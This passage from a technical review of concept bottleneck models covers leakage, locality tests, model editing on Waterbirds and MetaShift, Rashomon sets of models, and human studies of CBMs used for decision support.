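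$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The vectors $\bar c_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar c_i^{\,-}$ are the same for every image, while $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ depends on the image. $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept probability, which is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.95, the entropy is 0.29, so 71 per cent of that part remains. The method works because concept predictions tend to be less certain on shifted images. During training, MixCEM also randomly drops the image-dependent parts and learns to predict the label from the fixed vectors alone.

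MixCEM's largest gains were on noisy images from the animal dataset AwA2, with only a tenth of the dataset's concepts available. After corrections, it was up to about 48 points more accurate than a CEM and 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, the version designed for interventions. On clean images, MixCEM was slightly less accurate before any correction, scoring 88.7 per cent against 90.1 for the CEM and 89.3 for a standard classifier.

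If noise makes a concept unreadable to a person too, nobody can correct it, and MixCEM may still let the harmful information through. When the concept list was incomplete, corrections to MixCEM did not always bring its accuracy back to the level it had on clean images.

When the backgrounds changed in TravelingBirds, plain CBMs with all the concepts were more accurate than MixCEM before correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept values make it harder to learn the backgrounds. This does not explain why a hybrid CBM with extra unnamed values also beat MixCEM in that test. When the concept list was incomplete, MixCEM was the most accurate model.

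### Editing the model for every later image

An intervention changes a concept's value for one image. If a model has learned to associate tables with dogs, correcting the "dog" score in one photograph does not remove that association for other images. An edit changes the label predictor, for example by setting the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero, so it affects every later prediction.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested such edits on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what appears together in them. In one of ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures of tables did not. The researchers removed the weight on the misleading concept and, in a second version, also scaled up the class's other positive weights so that the total of its positive weights stayed the same. For example,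 if the weights for "table" were 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "wood" and 0.5 for "legs", the second version would remove the first and raise the other two to 3 and 1.

| Model | No edit | Weight removed | Removed and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Removing and rescaling gave the ordinary post-hoc CBM almost half the gain of fine-tuning and required no new images. The edit helped less when the model had a side channel, which could still carry information about the dog. The fine-tuned models were also CBMs, so the experiment does not compare editing a CBM with retraining a standard classifier.

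These edits require someone to know which concept is misleading. In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to remove. They did not know what was wrong with the training data. They took 34 seconds per model on average, and their choices raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the edits harmed the other classes.

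### Removing backgrounds on Waterbirds

Rao and colleagues edited their Discover-then-Name model on Waterbirds-100, a dataset similar to TravelingBirds but with only two classes. In the training set, all landbirds appear on land and all waterbirds on water. The test set also contains the opposite combinations. The model used five concepts per class, and the researchers tried keeping only those that describe birds.

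| Test images | Before the edit | Only bird concepts | Bird concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Keeping only bird concepts raised accuracy by about 14 or 15 points on the unfamiliar combinations and lowered it by less than two points on the familiar ones. A 20-point gap in accuracy remained between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the edit did not remove all of the background's influence.

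Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found that removing concepts can backfire. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, they asked six people to remove misleading concepts from post-hoc CBMs trained on the usual version of Waterbirds, where most but not all training birds have the expected background. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

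| Treatment | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then retrained normally | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retrained with CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the models, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, relied on backgrounds and neglected useful bird concepts. The small number of concepts cannot be the whole explanation, because Rao and colleagues' model used at most ten and still improved.

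After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining produced a model that gave large weights to the background concepts "water" and "bamboo" instead. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) demonstrates a related weakness of linear label predictors. When the researchers added noisy copies of existing concepts to the list, sparse linear models selected many of the copies. Removing one concept may therefore leave much of its information available through others.

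CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, changes the training data as well as the concept list. It uses the removed concepts' scores to estimate which training images contain the misleading cue. A small classifier then learns to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from randomly shuffled pairs. If it gives an image's pair a probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

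A waterbird on grass might have $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4, while a waterbird on a beach might have $\eta = 0.2$ and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts into images that follow the misleading pattern. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

The worst-group result varied widely across the six users' sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without blending did slightly better, at 55.6 per cent. Developers can also reweight the training data of a standard classifier, but the usual methods require them to label the misleading cue in each image. With the CBM, users only had to pick background concepts from a list. Neither Waterbirds study compares the accuracy of the resulting model with that of a standard classifier retrained using those labels.

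## What the concept scores encode

People who correct a concept or remove one from a model assume that its score tracks the named feature and that the label depends on the displayed scores. On CUB, both assumptions often fail. CBMs predict named concepts more accurately than a linear probe can recover them from a standard classifier. But some models use information that isn't in their displayed scores, and many scores respond to a different part of the bird from the one named in the concept.

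### Concepts inside a standard classifier

Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the layers of their standard classifiers to find out how well the internal values predict concepts.

| Test | Linear probe on a standard classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: concepts wrong | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Birds: F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Knee x-rays: RMSE of concept values | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knee x-rays: correlation with true values | 0.72 | 0.84 |

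A self-explaining neural network learns features intended to be interpretable but receives no concept labels. Probes on its x-ray features also had an RMSE of 0.68.

The x-ray results are good evidence that concept labels help, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. The bird results are harder to interpret. A developer could take the species that the standard classifier predicts and look up its row in CUB's class-level table. For the 82.5 per cent of photographs that the classifier gets right, all 112 concepts would be correct. If each wrong species differed from the right one in 20 concepts on average, the overall concept error would be

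$$0.175 \times \frac{20}{112} \approx 3.1\%,$$

slightly below the CBM's, although the classifier never learned any concepts. A low concept error on CUB therefore does not establish that a model detects the concepts in the photograph.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information about a concept is present, not that the classifier uses it to predict the label. A plain CBM has to predict the label from its concept scores, so the remaining question is what those scores contain.

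### Early tests of where the scores come from

Within a year of the first CBM results, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) raised doubts about what the scores encode. It used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. Saralajew and colleagues report that the maps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird instead of the wing or leg. According to Galliamov and colleagues, the maps raised these doubts for independent, sequential and joint training. Sequential and joint training also tended to put extra information about the image into the scores.

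These maps were only examples, so later studies measured how closely scores depend on the right part of an image. Saralajew and colleagues describe three of them:

- *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the most influential spot for each concept with CUB's marked body parts. With eight different backbones, most concepts of standard CBMs failed the test.
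- *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) masked parts of CUB photographs. The concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM changed by at most 3.5 points, whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one.
- *Locality-Aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deleted the region that a concept describes. The scores of Label-free CBMs kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value.

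A model can reasonably predict the colour of a wing that isn't visible in the photograph. Someone who recognises a crow by its head can infer that its hidden wings are black, and that inference is correct under CUB's class-level labels. But the score then reflects what crows usually look like, and a user may take it as a description of the photograph.

### Measuring leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* drew attention to a different problem, leakage, in which soft scores carry unintended information about the label or other concepts. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) introduced the concepts-task leakage (CTL) score to measure leakage about the label and the interconcept leakage (ICL) score to measure leakage about other concepts.

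Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two kinds of leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

$C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, and $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it, which may be a single score or a vector. As before, $I$ is mutual information. Leakage occurs when the model's representation contains more information about the label $Y$, or about another concept $C_j$, than the true concept does.

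Suppose half the photographs show crows and half show gulls. The concept "has wings" is true of both, so its true value provides zero bits about the species. If the model gives every crow a score of 0.98 and every gull 0.95, the score identifies the species, so it leaks one bit about the label. If only the crows have black legs, the same score also leaks one bit about the concept "black legs".

Parisini and colleagues found that their measures strongly predict how models respond to interventions, better than existing alternatives do. They also applied the measures to CEMs, whose concept vectors carry extra information about the label by design, and found interconcept leakage as well. An earlier version of the paper (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reported substantial leakage in CEMs regardless of the hyperparameters chosen.

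Measures of leakage based on mutual information rely on estimates, because mutual information is difficult to calculate when a representation is continuous or has many dimensions. Checking whether corrections improve a model cannot replace these measures, because Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM improved with corrections despite its leakage.

### Predicting the species from the displayed scores alone

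Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a model's displayed scores contain all the information behind its predictions. They trained CEMs and joint CBMs on CUB, then fitted linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If a probe is much less accurate than the model, the model may be using information that the scores don't contain. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to 0 or 1 and, for the CEMs, with the concept vectors.

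| Model and labels | Model itself | Graded scores | Rounded scores | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

A linear probe on the CEM's concept scores was less accurate than the CEM itself, by 7 points with class-level labels and 15 points with instance-level labels. A linear probe on the CEM's concept vectors recovered nearly all of the difference. A linear probe is therefore flexible enough for the test, and the information missing from the scores is in the vectors, which users do not see.

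The joint CBM also had a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels, although it has no concept vectors or side channel. This may be because its label predictor was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterwards. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The 15-point gap is much stronger evidence, especially since the joint CBM's gap with the same labels was only one point.

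With instance-level labels, rounding the scores made the CEM's probe 13 points less accurate, so the exact scores contained information about the species that the yes-or-no answers lacked. With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because each species has its own list of 0s and 1s. Hard scores alone therefore cannot keep species information out of CUB's concept layer.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

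To find out how that information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept score from a limited area of the photograph:

1. The backbone computes features at many locations. In a BagNet, a network designed for this purpose, each location depends only on a small square patch. In the ordinary network ResNet50, it can depend on most or all of the picture.
2. For each concept $i$, a separate layer turns the features at location $(u,v)$ into a vector $z_i(u,v)$.
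3. The model compares the direction of this vector with that of a learned concept vector $p_i$ and keeps the best match:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\; \frac{z_i(u,v)\cdot p_i}{\|z_i(u,v)\|\,\|p_i\|}.$$

The researchers trained these models only on class-level concept labels. They then froze the scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species, so the prediction depended only on the scores.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
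|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the largest patch covered about 2 per cent of the area. Restricting concept scores to such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points, to near the 37.5 per cent that classifiers reached from the true instance-level concepts. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a local patch.

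Part of the loss arises because a small patch may not show a whole wing pattern or the shape of a bird, so the model also has less legitimate evidence for some concepts. The BagNet also differs from ResNet50 in ways other than patch size. The match with the 37.5 per cent reference is loose, because that figure comes from instance-level labels, and the patch model reached only 25.2 per cent when trained on those labels. The researchers treat the experiment as evidence of a mechanism, not as an exact division of a CBM's accuracy.

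Joint training added species information to the concept scores even when the patches were small. With 33-pixel patches, including the label loss raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 per cent. Joint training does not always lower concept accuracy, because the joint CBM of Koh and colleagues predicted concepts slightly better than their other CBMs did. The effect probably depends on the network and on the weight of the concept loss.

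Another possible source is the length of the feature vector. An ordinary CBM computes a concept score as

$$w_i \cdot z = \|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $z$ contains the image features, $w_i$ the weights for concept $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A longer $z$ can push many scores to extreme values at once, even if its direction fits none of the concepts better. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. They infer that length carries species information. However, this CBM was much less accurate than their others to begin with, and restricting the scores to a narrow range may also have made the label predictor harder to train.

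### Predicting wings from the head

The patch models let researchers trace a score to the exact patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues compared that patch's position with the body-part locations marked in CUB. They counted a match if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the correct part, and tested only visible concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level training | Instance-level training |
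|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

After training on class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. These labels give every crow the same list of concepts, so recognizing a crow by its head is enough to predict "black wing". Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because they can differ between two photographs of the same species.

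They do not remove it. A stricter test used concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch lay closer to the named part than to the other one. It did so 52 per cent of the time after class-level training and 57 per cent after instance-level training, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Tails and legs may also be difficult because they are small and the model's grid of locations is coarse.

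### Blurring the relevant part

Models without local patches need a different test. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part named by a concept and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred random regions and unrelated body parts.

Blurring the part named in a concept lowered the CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average. This drop was 0.017 larger than with a random blur and 0.003 larger than with a blur over an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a user comparing the displayed concepts before and after would find little to explain the new prediction.

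The model with 33-pixel patches responded more strongly. Its scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than with a random blur. But they fell by 0.755 when the blur covered the head and by only 0.135 when it covered other parts. This agrees with the location test, since the scores depended on local evidence that was often in the wrong place.

The drop in the CEM's probability may understate how much the blur affected its internal values, because a fall in a concept's logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. But the displayed probability is little help to someone who wants to know whether the model detected the wing.

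### Attempts to remove the extra information

Hard scores, which Havasi and colleagues propose as a remedy, can lower accuracy, depending on the training method. In the CUB comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, joint training gave 70.8 per cent species accuracy with soft scores and 65.0 per cent with hard ones, while independent training gave 63.9 and 64.4 per cent. All four models predicted 95.6 per cent of the concepts correctly. The soft model may have relied on leakage, which would explain the six-point drop under joint training, but hard scores may also be more difficult to train.

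Another remedy is Galliamov and colleagues' penalty on surplus image information. Their method aims to maximise

$$I(Z; \hat C) + I(\hat C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; \hat C),$$

where $Z$ is the network's hidden representation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms keep the concepts connected to that representation and useful for predicting the label. The researchers report substantially less leakage with this penalty. It also raised the accuracy of the independently trained hard CBM from 64.4 to as much as 69.1 per cent.

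The objective discourages the scores from encoding image details that do not help predict the label, but it does not directly prevent leakage about the label itself. In the example with crows and gulls, the "has wings" score leaks one bit about the species. That bit raises the objective by 1 through the second term and lowers it by $\beta$ through the third, so the objective still rewards the leak when $\beta$ is below 1. The loss on the concept labels has to discourage this leakage.

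*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) focuses on which concepts contribute to a prediction. It introduces a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution and reports that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the label. This restriction would stop "magistrate" from helping to identify a crow, but it would not guarantee that a relevant score, such as the one for "black wing", depends on the wing.

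Other methods encourage the model to use the right region of the image, some by adding a training loss for location and others by computing concepts from separate image segments. Saralajew and colleagues note that these methods do not guarantee locality, because a deep network's internal map may not line up with the photograph. One segment-based method treats each CUB photograph as a single part because it has no segments for that dataset.

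### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, because the label predictor then needs other information from the image. He proposes keeping that information where corrections will not erase it.

He calls such leakage benign and defines it by dividing each concept's representation into two parts. $\bar C_i$ is the part that a correction changes, and $R_i$ is the remainder. Two conditions must hold:

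$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders $R$ to contain all the label information in the image that the true concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires the correctable part to contribute what the true concept would. The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$.

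His extra loss term, $L_{\text{int}}$, is the label error that remains once every concept has been corrected. The label predictor then receives the true concepts $C$ and the remainders $R$. If it is flexible enough, its lowest possible loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. $H(Y \mid C)$ depends only on the data, so reducing the loss means storing more useful information in $R$. For two equally common sparrows with identical concepts, $H(Y \mid C)$ is one bit, and the loss reaches zero only when $R$ supplies that bit.

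The proof assumes that corrections change only the intended part of the representation, so it establishes sufficiency but not localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga bases the case for localisation on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. He argues that once training supplies the true value of "black wing" in a fixed place, using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

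His main example is the hybrid CBM, which has 500 unnamed values in addition to its 22 concepts. It was about 26 points more accurate on CUB than an independent CBM, although the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 per cent.

He also compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same in both. Two independent CBMs with different random starting weights shared 4.45, while a hybrid CBM trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the independent one. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses concepts much as a non-leaky model does.

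This comparison leaves out most of what the hybrid model uses. For example, five concepts that each add 1 to a species' total would contribute 5 points, while 500 unnamed values that each add 0.02 would contribute 10. Since the hybrid was so much more accurate with equally good concept predictions, the unnamed values probably decided many of its answers. A list of the five largest weights would not show their influence. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would test it more directly, because it measures how often the label changes without the unnamed values.

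Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such concerns that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. The second claim conflates explaining a model's output with explaining the birds. A non-leaky model can explain its output more fully than the hybrid does, even though it explains less about the birds. For example, an independent CBM with hard scores and a linear label predictor may be unable to distinguish the two sparrows, but a user can see that this is because their concepts are the same. The hybrid can distinguish the sparrows, but in a way that is hidden from the user.

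His results show that corrections can still help a leaky model. With all 112 CUB concepts, every leaky model he tested improved with corrections, although a CEM trained without RandInt improved very little. On an animal task with only nine of 85 concepts, adding $L_{\text{int}}$ made even joint CBMs that pass on probabilities more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction. Their accuracy dropped when corrections began, because each correction overwrote leaked information.

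Leakage can also encourage memorisation. In a test with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 per cent of the unnamed values during training to discourage models from memorising the images. He treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks, and sets aside leakage poisoning, the harm that leakage can do on noisy images.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want to identify its source before attributing a model's accuracy to its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition does not identify that source, because it concerns where information is held in the model, not which part of the photograph it comes from. A model could meet both of his conditions and still predict "black wing" from the bird's head. Its AUC would not reveal the problem either, because the same shortcut also predicts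 the class-level labels.

### Equally accurate models with different concepts

Even a model with accurate scores may rely on just one of many workable sets of concepts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for CBMs that perform almost equally well but use different concepts in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. The full collection of such models is called a Rashomon set. A model could belong to it only if its combined label and concept error was within 0.03 of a reference model's.

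The researchers trained ten CBMs at once on a shared, frozen backbone, with a small set of adjustable weights for each model. The training objective penalised the worst label loss and the worst concept loss among the ten, and rewarded differences between the models' concept scores. For each accepted model, they then listed the ten concepts that most influenced its predictions.

On CUB, the lists contained 63 different concepts. The total would be 10 if all ten models relied on the same concepts and 100 if their lists never overlapped. Ordinary CBMs, which were not trained to differ and varied only in their random starting weights, produced 51. The concepts that matter most to a CBM can therefore depend heavily on chance.

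Models can differ greatly in their reasons for the same prediction. When predicting "beaver" in the animal dataset AwA2, one model relied mainly on the absence of features such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another gave more weight to gnawing teeth and small size. All the concept predictions behind these explanations were correct, so checking them would not tell a user which model to prefer.

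Models can differ this much because the concept labels specify whether a concept is present but not how high its score should be. Suppose one model gives "spots" a logit of 4 and "claws" a logit of 0.2, and another has these values swapped. Both correctly predict that the animal has spots and claws, but the cosine similarity of their scores is only about 0.1. For bobcats and leopards, Feng and colleagues' ten models had an average similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.85 for models with different random starting weights. Leakage also depends on this freedom in how high a score can be.

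If a developer has several good models and finds that one relies on "jungle" to recognise deer, they can choose another that gives that concept less weight. On the face dataset CelebA, ten models had similar accuracy, but a measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a developer could choose a fairer model without losing accuracy.

The varied models also did better on two similar songbirds. Their average accuracy was 92.0 per cent on indigo buntings, compared with 88.7 per cent for models with different random starting weights, and 81.3 per cent on blue grosbeaks, compared with 72.7 per cent. CUB's usual test set has only about 30 photographs of each species, so these gains amount to between one and three more photographs classified correctly per model.

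Feng and colleagues warn that a developer could also pick the model with the most appealing explanations after seeing the results. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance, checking the models for misleading concepts, or reporting the whole set of models along with the chosen one.

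## Experiments with people

People make more accurate decisions with a CBM's help than with no help, at least on simple tasks. It is less clear whether the concepts help people more than the predicted label alone does. In the largest study, people who saw or edited concepts did slightly better than people who saw only the label, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Emails and sparrows

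In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested 705 people on two tasks. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether the bird in a CUB photograph was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the email task to be familiar but its concepts vague, such as "operational tone", and the bird task to be unfamiliar but its concepts clear, such as "striped chest".

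Each person worked under one of four conditions:

- **No help.** The person saw only the email or photograph.
- **Label only.** The person also saw the label that the CBM predicted.
- **Visible concepts.** The person saw the label and six boxes, one per concept. A box was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not.
- **Editable concepts.** The person saw the same boxes and could click on them to switch concepts on or off. The model then recomputed the label.

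Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. The software chose the items so that the CBM was right on eight and wrong on two. Someone who always copied the CBM's label would therefore score 80 per cent, and someone who guessed would score about 50. The five most accurate people in each condition won a £5 bonus.

The researchers trained the concept predictor and the linear label predictor independently. They used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts, and checked the concept values by hand, because CUB's class-level labels often mark hidden parts as present.

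| Condition | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Visible concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help raised accuracy significantly, with no significant differences between them. On birds, visible concepts and editable concepts each raised accuracy significantly compared with no help, but the label alone did not.

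With birds, neither concept condition differed significantly from the label-only condition, so the results don't show that concepts helped more than the label did. The estimated odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the label alone, but the statistical model's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1, so the true effect could be substantial or zero.

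People could have scored 80 per cent by copying the model every time. The best results were only three points higher, and the label-only group on birds scored slightly below 80 per cent. Most of the improvement over working without help could therefore have come from following a model that was usually right.

### Did the concepts work as a field guide?

The two concept conditions also differed from the others in their instructions, which described all six features and the class each one suggested. In the bird task, pictures showed where on the body to look. People in the other conditions saw three example photographs of each species but did not receive the feature descriptions.

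Someone who had read that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow could use the rule and ignore the model. The higher accuracy with concepts could therefore come partly from learning to identify the birds. A fifth condition, with the list of features but no model, would have separated this effect from that of seeing the model's concept predictions.

The list was especially informative for the birds, because the researchers chose six concepts whose class-level labels differ between the two species, so any one of them is enough to tell the species apart in CUB's table. The label predictor identified every test bird correctly when it received the true class-level concepts. On emails, it was 93 per cent accurate with the dataset's concept labels.

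The email concepts were harder for both people and the model. When two of the researchers labelled the test items, they agreed on 90 per cent of the bird concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts. The model detected only 7 per cent of the emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, and 24 per cent of those labelled as asking for a reply. A person who looked at the boxes would often have found them wrong or debatable.

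### When the model is wrong

Seeing the concepts could help people most when the predicted label is wrong, because they might notice a mistaken concept and reject the label. The email study gives some support for this. On emails that the CBM misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label ($p = 0.047$).

People with no help did about as well on these emails as people who could see the concepts, according to the statistical model. Seeing the concepts may therefore have kept the wrong label from misleading people without making them better at spotting fraud than they would have been alone. Editable concepts gave no significant advantage over the label on these emails.

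The bird study did not repeat the result. When the model was right, people with no help identified 74 per cent of the birds, compared with 85 per cent for label-only, 90 per cent for visible concepts and 89 per cent for editable concepts. When it was wrong, people with editable concepts scored 60 per cent. The accuracy of the other groups on these birds follows approximately from

$$\text{overall accuracy} = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy when right} + 0.2 \times \text{accuracy when wrong}.$$

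This gives about 69 per cent for people with no help, 55 for those who saw only the label and 50 for those who saw the concepts. Rounding could shift each figure by four or five points. None of the differences on these birds was significant, although the gap between the no-help and visible-concepts groups came close ($p = 0.058$). If the pattern is real, people who saw the concepts followed the model's mistakes at least as often as people who saw only the label.

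### People who never edited a concept

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The rest mostly edited as intended. On birds, people edited 33 per cent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. On emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited a concept, accuracy on birds with editable concepts rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly higher than the 79 per cent for label-only ($p = 0.049$). They conclude that active use is important for getting the full benefit of a CBM.

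The comparison has a self-selection problem. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but people chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested in birds. The label-only group also contained less careful people, but nobody could identify and remove them because that group had nothing to edit.

Suppose 65 per cent of people are careful and score 86 per cent, while the rest are hasty and score 77 per cent, whatever help they receive. Every group would then average

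$$0.65 \times 86 + 0.35 \times 77 \approx 83\%.$$

Removing the hasty people from only one group would raise its average to 86 per cent, even though the help had no effect.

Self-selection may not explain the whole difference. If editable concepts raised overall accuracy by the observed four points, and only the 65 per cent who edited benefited, their accuracy would have risen by about six points on average. This estimate is as uncertain as the four-point difference, which was not significant. Comparing editable concepts with concepts that people could see but not edit isolates the effect of editing itself. Accuracy with the latter was 82 per cent, and the difference was not significant even after the researchers excluded the people who never edited.

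Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it fully explains the result, because removing the same kind of people from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. Their own results weaken this argument. The removal raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with no help, from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 on birds. The increase was larger for birds, but the people who edited were more accurate in both studies.

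They also attribute the improvement on birds mainly to photographs that the model got wrong, but those it got right contributed more to the overall gain, about 1.6 points compared with about 1 point. Accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent where the model was wrong and only from 89 to 91 per cent where it was right, but the model was right on four times as many photographs. The advantage over label-only was also significant only where the model was right.

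The results for individual photographs were similar. People identified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they edited at least one concept, and 79 per cent when they edited none. The difference remained among people who edited at least once during the study, so it does not come only from differences between people. It could still arise if people edited concepts on the photographs they examined most closely. On emails, accuracy was almost the same with edits (82 per cent) and without (83 per cent).

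In the bird study, the researchers also excluded 209 of the original 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed the checks, 130 were in the no-help condition. The researchers suggest that people in this condition were not used to reading text on the screen and may have missed the instructions in the checks. After the first 400 participants, they stopped assigning people completely at random so that every condition would have enough people. Limiting the analysis to the first 400 gave the same results. But if the exclusions removed the least attentive people, they probably made the no-help group look better.

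### Confidence and trust

Concepts did not make people more confident about emails. On birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than people with no help, with a median rating of 4 compared with 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Neither concept condition differed significantly in confidence from the label-only condition.

Bogani and colleagues measured trust with eight questions after the task and found no significant difference between the three kinds of help. When they left out people who never edited, one answer differed in both studies. People who had edited concepts agreed less than label-only users that the system could do better than a human novice. On a seven-point scale, the editors' median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 for label-only users. Editing may have made the model's mistakes more noticeable, but this comparison has the same self-selection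 problem as the one for accuracy.

Visible mistakes might also lead people to reject a correct label. The researchers examined this for birds whose species the model had predicted correctly. With visible concepts, each additional concept error was associated with 28 per cent lower odds that a person would follow the label, but there was no such reduction with editable concepts. The difference between the two conditions was significant ($p = 0.042$), but the effect within each condition was not. No photograph had more than two concept errors, so the test was unlikely to measure the effect precisely.

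### Dermatologists and blackjack players

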